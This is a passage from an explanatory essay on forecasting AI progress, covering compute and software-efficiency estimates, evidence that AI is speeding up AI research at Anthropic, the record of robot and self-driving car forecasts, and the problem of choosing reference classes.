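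Buyers of computing can adapt too. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an expert says companies limit heavy users and send easy questions to smaller models. Hardware makers can also build systems better suited to AI agents, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw computing capacity.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that any one shortage will stop AI, but new supply takes time. Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years once they have the equipment and permits, while memory buyers may have to wait until 2028 and a new transmission line can take a decade. If demand keeps multiplying in the meantime, today's orders will be too small when they arrive. Prices also can't remove the limit on AI's share of world output. They can shift money and electricity to AI from other uses, but that again increases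 AI's share, and the larger the share, the more AI developers have to pay to outbid everyone else.

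## How far can better software make up for slower growth in hardware?

Better software could make up for a large part of a slowdown in hardware, but it probably can't yet replace hardware growth. Each year developers need several times less compute to reach the same level of AI performance, a gain that doesn't require building new hardware. However, part of the gain seems to come from applying a few good ideas with ever more compute, and researchers also need compute to test new ideas. AI's growing role in research may be allowing software to make up for more of a slowdown, though much of the best evidence is confidential.

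### Measuring progress in software

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute different models need to reach the same performance. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reach it, and plot their training compute against their release dates. The other is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and time. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates by Ho and colleagues, by Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. These estimates mostly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

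| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's essay, all stages of training, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy, which leaves few models to compare and can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that difference implies a gain of 5^12, or more than 240-million-fold, in a year. The statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 model by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have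 equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose that growth in training compute slows from fivefold a year to 49% a year, the rate at which chips have been improving per dollar. If software efficiency triples every year, effective compute (training compute times efficiency) grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. To keep it growing 15-fold, software would have to improve tenfold a year, about twice as many orders of magnitude a year as before. This calculation assumes that software progress wouldn't slow when hardware progress does, and there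 are two reasons to doubt that.

### Better data and a few ideas that need scale

Past gains in software may have depended on growing compute. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs aren't very different. The essay suggests two explanations: better data and innovations that help only at large scale.

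Developers used to train models on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter their data heavily, pay specialist companies for more, and use other AI models to write some of it. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. But efficiency estimates typically leave out the teacher's training compute, even though the teacher has to be trained first. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but is less help in reaching new ones.

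The best evidence on scale comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

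The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 to reach a higher one. They extrapolated these trends to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to an early form of transformer accounted for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

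When a new design's advantage over an old one grows with scale, that single invention can look like a steady stream of them. Suppose the advantage grows with the square root of compute, and developers quadruple their compute every year. Measured efficiency then doubles every year even if nobody has another new idea, but these gains stop once compute stops growing.

The exact share is much less certain than the basic pattern. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay cites an earlier version of the study, which put the total above 20,000-fold. According to the essay, models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

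Cunningham and colleagues accept that past software progress helped more at large scales, but suggest that developers may have found methods that work best there because they expected to keep scaling up. If budgets stayed flat, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### The case that software escapes physical limits

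If software could keep improving without more hardware, the physical-technology class would matter much less to forecasts of what AI can do, because a company can install a better program on chips it already owns, while a power plant takes years to build. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, scored substantially higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though the two models used about the same training compute.

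AI systems also do a growing share of the research that improves them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, but Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

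Better AI does better research, which produces even better AI in a feedback loop. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, estimates how far such loops could go. Forethought calls it a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Remaining room | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude | AI could learn far more efficiently than a person does |
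| Chip technology | About 6 | Chips could approach the minimum energy for erasing a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, and solar power could raise total energy capture 3,000-fold |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10^29 for training and that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. On those assumptions, AI learns five orders of magnitude less efficiently than the brain. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

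Those first five orders of magnitude depend on the guess about GPT-6. If a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, were enough to match a person, AI would be less than three orders of magnitude behind, and the midpoint would fall to between nine and ten.

The chip estimate rests on firmer physics. If each operation erases about ten bits, the minimum energy for erasing a bit allows up to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. But the current kind of chip can achieve only about two of those six orders of magnitude. The production estimate depends mostly on construction, because it requires covering much more of the Earth with solar panels.

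Having room to improve also doesn't mean progress will be fast. An improvement of twelve orders of magnitude would take 25 years at threefold a year and 12 years at tenfold. Improving chip efficiency by six orders of magnitude would take about 40 years at the recent rate of 40% a year. Forethought adds that progress could slow long before any physical limit, because further improvements may be harder to find.

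### Experiments need chips too

The second reason to doubt that software would keep its pace is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Small tests aren't always enough. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

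A shortage of compute would slow research less if researchers could make up for it with extra thinking, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, twice as much when σ is 1, and only about 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5.

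The same number determines how much extra labor is worth when compute is fixed. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute K and labor L, is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, both inputs start at 1, and compute stays there while AI multiplies the labor.

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
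|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much | 30 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times as much | 2,550 | 100 | 2.0 |

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and in this example even an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

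The two models give different results because they measure compute differently. The first measures raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for the experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

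Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The OpenAI estimate above implies a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant, but the second model could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The first model's result also changed more than it should have when Whitfill and Wu took the size of training runs into account. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

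A middle value would mean that slower hardware slows software without stopping it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and research compute both triple every year, so does their combined contribution. If compute stops growing while labor keeps tripling, the contribution grows only 1.8-fold a year, and labor would have to grow more than sevenfold a year to restore the old pace.

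The need for human work could also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit the value of the rest. More capable AI eases this limit by reducing the share of tasks that need people. However, the model leaves out compute for experiments.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

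The best evidence on this question comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models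 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Public models alone also gave a lower estimate, about 1.7, before METR added newer models, including unreleased ones, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One of these could be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models. Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so part of the acceleration could come from comparing a mixture of old and new methods with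 the new methods alone.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival companies move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz says they also include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must trust its conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR saw the evidence, so its judgment deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but even METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

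Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Software is only one source of AI progress, so doubling the total pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, as in the σ = 1 column above, that takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of the increase. Cotra suggests the figure is now nearer ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

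Tadepalli objects that METR's 80% is too high for AI's share of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and part of the credit should go to that compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is then below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that alone doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

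In the earlier example, software had to improve about twice as fast to offset the loss of most growth in training compute. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's software has already sped up by at least that much, but while the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. If Tadepalli is right, much of the gain would disappear once that growth slowed.

Software could fully replace hardware growth only if AI progress kept speeding up with no increase in compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

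The threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that it improved threefold a year. With the tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's essay, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the model assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If many of them help only with more compute, the true threshold is higher.

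Companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing more data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much research AI performs and how a company divides its compute. The most useful figures for forecasting would be how much compute went into each new model and into experiments, tracked over several years. If software kept improving quickly at a company whose compute had stopped growing, that would be much stronger evidence than any current estimate.

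## What happened to past forecasts of robots and self-driving cars?

Most forecasts of robots came true late, in part, or not at all. Factories now use about five million industrial robots, and small cleaning robots are common in homes, but the general household helper that forecasters have expected since the 1960s hasn't arrived. Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, years later than executives predicted. These delays matter for AI because robots contain computers, and their chips improved about as fast as anyone had hoped, so something else must have caused the delays.

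### Sixty years of predicted dates

Experts surveyed by RAND in 1964 expected robots to be widely used for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection by about 1990. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of forecasts, less than half of which came true, included "extensive use of robots" by the end of the century.

Joseph Engelberger's company, Unimation, installed the first industrial robot at a General Motors plant in 1961. He later promoted robots for hospitals and homes. A robot called HelpMate was carrying meals and supplies around a hospital by the end of the 1980s, but his household robot never reached the market.

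In 1999 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted four generations of robots, with minds comparable to a lizard's by 2010, a mouse's by 2020, a monkey's by 2030 and a person's by 2040. He expected the first generation to be as big as people and do simple chores, and he tied each generation to a level of computing power. Computers were powerful enough for the lizard-like robot by 2010, but nobody had built it by then. Simon and Newell had made much the same mistake about chess.

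Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, compared robotics with the personal-computer business of the mid-1970s in a 2007 article called *A Robot in Every Home*. In effect, he was putting robots in the computing reference class. He expected robots to become a "nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives" but wrote that nobody could say when, or even whether, the industry would take off. He also mentioned that South Korea's government hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013.

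Carmakers and technology companies gave firmer dates. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts all 18 as misses. He may have picked the boldest forecasts, and he defines "self-driving" strictly, but selection alone can't easily explain why all 18 missed.

| Forecast | Expected by | Outcome |
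|---|---|---|
| RAND's experts, 1964: wide use of robots for services such as housework | About 1990 | Small cleaning robots, decades later |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: "extensive use of robots" | 2000 | Mostly in factories |
| Moravec, 1999: person-sized robots that vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage | 2010 | Small vacuums only |
| South Korea's government, cited by Gates in 2007: a robot in every home | 2013 | Missed |
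| Ford, 2016: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel, for ride services | 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Service began in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Target cut to about 60 a month later |
| Waymo, 2025: five more American cities | End of 2026 | Met by September |
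| A humanoid company's CEO: robots in 10% of American households | 2030 | Not yet due |

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, is the exception. It opened in the two cities it had promised for 2025 and then in all five promised for 2026. Waymo was extending a service that already worked, while Ford and Tesla were promising something neither had done. Similarly, forecasts of Falcon 9's launch count were about a rocket already in service, while forecasts of Starship's first flight to orbit were about something it had never done.

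### What arrived instead

The robots that did spread mostly do one job in places that suit them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled in seven years. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which covers robots outside factories, includes only sales by the 238 suppliers sampled, so actual sales are probably higher.

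| Type of robot | Number in 2025 | Growth on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 9% |
| Industrial robots installed | More than 600,000 | 11% |
| Consumer robots sold, mainly for the home | 34.2 million | 37% |
| Transport and logistics robots sold | 117,500 | 21% |
| Full-size humanoids sold | About 7,000 | – |

The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in ten years.

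The number of robotaxis is growing much faster, from a small base. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and gives Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars across the 13 areas, about twice the total that Brooks gives for August 2025.

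Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It now drives nearly half its miles in the state without a passenger.

The United States has roughly 280 million motor vehicles, and about one in 80,000 is a Waymo. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year, it would take almost ten years to reach 1% of the total. A forecaster could therefore have been right that driverless taxis would work by the mid-2020s and still badly wrong about how many people would use them.

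These taxis also need more human help than early forecasts implied. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks describes three groups of people behind Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't decide, and gig workers go out to fix small problems such as a door a passenger left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, but Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles. Every request reduces the savings from not having a driver.

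### Brooks's forecasts and how they fared

Brooks is a useful guide because Brooks's forecasts have dates and Brooks has built and sold robots in large numbers. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Another of Brooks's companies, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018.

Brooks gave each of the 2018 predictions one or more of three labels: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Brooks never edits the original wording and plans to keep marking the predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic until 2050. Many readers in 2018 thought the predictions were very pessimistic, but in January 2026 Brooks concluded that they had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

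| Brooks's forecast in 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023–2027 | Brooks credits large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major American city | 2032 at the earliest | Waymo offered something close by the start of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | 2028 at the earliest | Waymo is in 13 or 14 |
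| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any home, including steps | 2026 at the earliest | Brooks has seen none |
| Robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2028 at the earliest | Brooks has seen no plausible demonstration |
| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | 2028 at the earliest | Brooks knows of no reliable demonstration of even one |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | Little progress except in suction grippers |

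The "no earlier than" label makes a good score easier to get, because such a forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date. If the package-carrying robot did not arrive until 2045, the forecast of 2028 at the earliest would still count as accurate. When Brooks admits to optimism about these items, he is judging how far off they now look.

Brooks may also have been too pessimistic about taxis. In the scorecard, Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one Brooks had predicted for 2032 or later, but withholds full credit because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where a passenger wants. Brooks says a Waymo recently refused to stop at the right house. These are real shortcomings, but most passengers would probably still say they had ridden in a driverless taxi.

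Brooks's forecast for 50 cities looks safe, though Waymo has expanded faster than Brooks expected. In mid-2026 Brooks expected Waymo to finish the year with ten cities, and noted that it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo had already passed ten by September, so it would need to grow a little under fourfold. But it took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars helped cause an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco.

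### Humanoid robots in 2026

People now make the kind of promises about humanoid robots that they made about self-driving cars in 2017. In March 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the gap in humanoids' abilities "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later Brooks wrote that even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from their first profitable use. He also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He could be right even if dexterity improves markedly from its present level.

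The International Federation of Robotics puts 2025 sales of humanoids taller than 140 centimeters for commercial and professional use at about 7,000. It calls humanoid pilot projects impressive but says most uses are still specialized and often need a remote operator. It lists high costs, missing safety standards and the lack of a strong business case as the main obstacles. Pras Velagapudi, the technology chief at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company was still working out how to build a humanoid "that does useful work".

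Meeting the most ambitious forecast would require robots in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes. Starting from 7,000 in 2025, annual sales would have to more than quadruple every year through 2030, even if every robot sold worldwide went to an American home and none wore out. By comparison, industrial robot installations grew by 11% last year.

Robot learning has advanced more than one would guess from sales figures. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, a model trained on web text and images as well as robot data, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot controlled by its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. That is a step toward the robot Moravec expected in 2010, but this robot had wheels, so it couldn't have managed the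 steps in Brooks's forecast, and it picked things up with simple grippers.

The evidence so far favors Brooks on hands, but less than one year of his ten-year forecast has passed, and Huang's "few years" aren't over either. Brooks has described how people can grasp an object they can't see, hold several small objects in one hand while moving them around, and use their elbows, hips and bellies to carry a pile of packages. His forecast would be wrong if ordinary commercial robots could do these things at a useful speed before 2036.

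### Why robots lagged behind the computers inside them

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but there was no similar record of what people's fingers feel during tasks such as tying shoelaces. Many companies now train humanoids on videos of people at work, and Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that this can't work. As Robotics and Automation News (2025) explains, the videos leave out touch and force, on which human dexterity depends. The gripping surfaces of one hand have about 17,000 touch receptors, according to The Robot Report. They detect force, slip, friction and texture, which is how a person knows to grip a wet glass more tightly.

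Developers can collect better data by having people operate robots remotely, but each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time and a working robot. RT-2 and π0.5 show that knowledge from the web can reduce how much robot data a developer needs. A model can learn from web data that plates go in the sink, but it still needs robot data to learn how hard to hold them.

The most successful robot grippers avoid the problem of touch. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it picks up, so the robot mainly has to choose where to place it. Companies that ship goods through automated warehouses choose plastic bags that suction won't tear. Vision models have helped robots choose where to place the cup, which depends mostly on seeing the object. They help much less with buttoning a shirt, where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it feels.

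A household robot has to be reliable as well as capable, because even rare failures add up over a long job. If a job takes 200 movements and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. The robot can often correct a harmless mistake, such as dropping a sock, by trying again, but it can't undo an injury caused by dropping a person.

Driving shows how long it takes to prove that serious failures are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles. If a robotaxi has exactly the same rate, the chance that it will drive m million miles without a fatal crash is

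e^(−m/100)

If self-driving cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company therefore needs about that many miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as people. A fleet of 100 cars driving 100 miles a day each would need 82 years. Companies can measure the rate of minor crashes sooner because they are more common, and simulation helps find faults, but neither proves that the worst crashes will be rare.

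Some failures appear only at scale. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and the company suspended its service.

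One bad failure can also end a business. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

**Hardware cost.** Robots have benefited from progress in other industries. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, notes that smartphones brought cheap cameras and motion sensors, while electric scooters brought powerful motors and better batteries. A $3 processor in a household appliance now outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years ago. But a robot that lifts a box needs motors and a frame strong enough to lift it, however good its software is. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines might be four times larger than necessary, in which case shrinking them would cut their price at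 most fourfold. This limit is rough, since mass production could also cut costs. Even so, AI chips achieve a similar fall in about three and a half years.

**Safety approval.** Safety rules generally keep people away from industrial robots, according to Deccan Herald. A humanoid in a home can't work behind a fence, and if someone presses the usual emergency button, which cuts power to the motors, a robot that balances on two legs may fall on them. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Makers have responded with lighter humanoids, which do less damage when they fall but aren't strong enough to help an old person out of bed. Rethink Robotics solved a similar problem for its robots' arms with a circuit that used the motors as brakes when the power went off, so an engineering solution for legs may also exist. Better AI models might make falls less common,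 but they can't reduce a robot's weight.

### Which kinds of AI face the same delays

AI that acts in the physical world faces all of these obstacles, so the history of robots is good evidence for using the physical-technology class to forecast it. AI that works through a computer avoids most of them. It doesn't have to handle objects, its training data already exists in large quantities, developers can test it millions of times without breaking anything, and people can often undo its mistakes.

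Brooks's own forecasts show some of this difference. The next big thing in AI arrived in 2023, the earliest year Brooks had allowed for, while the home robots are late even by Brooks's forecasts. In the January scorecard, Brooks calls humanoid promises "delusional" but praises the rapid progress of coding assistants. However, a few items from one forecaster can't establish a rule, and these include exceptions in both directions. Driverless taxis nearly met Brooks's definition years earlier than forecast. A conversational agent that remembers its past and doesn't repeat itself, which is pure software, took longer than Brooks had expected.

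Self-driving cars are also a weak example of slow hardware, because the cars already existed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls seeing a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. For the next three decades, self-driving cars mainly lacked software that could handle unusual situations and proof that it was safe. Both problems can also delay software-only AI. An AI that approves loans or sets drug doses may be right 99.9% of the time and still need a person to check it, because a rare mistake could do too much harm. The history of robotaxis is therefore most relevant to office jobs where errors are serious and hard to reverse.

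Brooks argues more broadly that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, because companies are slow to change how they work. The main example is the operating system Linux, which appeared in 1991 but wasn't adopted by Microsoft until 2012. By then, Linux was already running on many servers and Android phones, and Microsoft had a strong reason to wait because it sold a competing product. Brooks is more convincing in saying that hardware takes even longer, since someone has to build every additional unit.

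AI that works through a computer could eventually help robots catch up by writing their control software or designing better hands and touch sensors. That would shorten the research, but companies would still have to test each design on real objects, get it approved and manufacture it. So a forecaster who expects AI to do most software work by a certain year can't assume that robots will do most housework soon afterward.

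## How should a forecaster choose or combine reference classes?

No single reference class suits all of advanced AI, so a forecaster does better to choose one for each input. The forecast then depends heavily on whether fast-advancing inputs can replace slow ones. Even with this approach, no past class shows how much computing power advanced AI will need.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many reference classes. A case with ten yes-or-no features belongs to 1,024 (2^10), because a class can either require or ignore each of the case's features. These classes usually have different averages, so a forecaster who looks at the averages first can find a class to support almost any forecast.

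In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, then 37, was likely to live. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear program, but Kim is the only member of that class.

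Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since Kim's chance of reaching 70 then has no value until somebody names a group. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every other account of probability has a version of the problem. His answer was to treat all probabilities as conditional. On this view, a North Korean man has one chance of reaching 70 and a member of Kim's family has another, but no chance is independent of such a description. A forecaster who needs one number still has to decide which description to use.

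Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can minimize the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case. A forecaster can therefore test a choice of class on hundreds of product prices or building projects, but not on the arrival of advanced AI, which will happen at most once.

In online debates about AI, critics complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side treats one reference class as obviously right and considers the matter closed. One side groups forecasts of superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. The other groups them with the farming and industrial revolutions, which did create new worlds.

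Some critics propose that a new case belongs in a class only if it differs from its members no more than they differ from one another. This rules out many weak analogies, but a forecaster can get around it by widening the class. For example, AI fits easily among "new technologies", which range from candles to hard disks, but a class that wide is almost useless for prediction.

### Four tests of a class

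Kahneman and Tversky told forecasters to use similar cases but gave no further rule for finding them, as *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out. Four tests can narrow the choice of reference class for AI.

**Do the same causes operate?** Manheim argues that a reference class makes sense only given a model of what produces the outcome. For example, when Tesla's share price reached $1,800, it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but that range was no help in forecasting the price from there. Someone who models share prices as random walks would instead look at how much similar shares move.

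Forecasters can classify AI's hardware by the physics of shrinking and of interacting parts, which groups chips with computing, and power plants and robots with physical technology. But nobody knows what would make an AI system capable of a scientist's whole job, so forecasters can't use this test to tell which past cases resemble that step.

A forecaster should be able to choose a reference class without knowing how the technologies in it turned out. The computing-like class is usually defined as technologies that have improved quickly and steadily, so anyone who puts AI in it has assumed the conclusion. A fairer definition would use features that were visible at the start, such as small units, or moving information instead of energy. In 1960, a forecaster who classed solar panels with small, factory-made products would have expected them to become cheap, while one who classed them with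 power sources would not.

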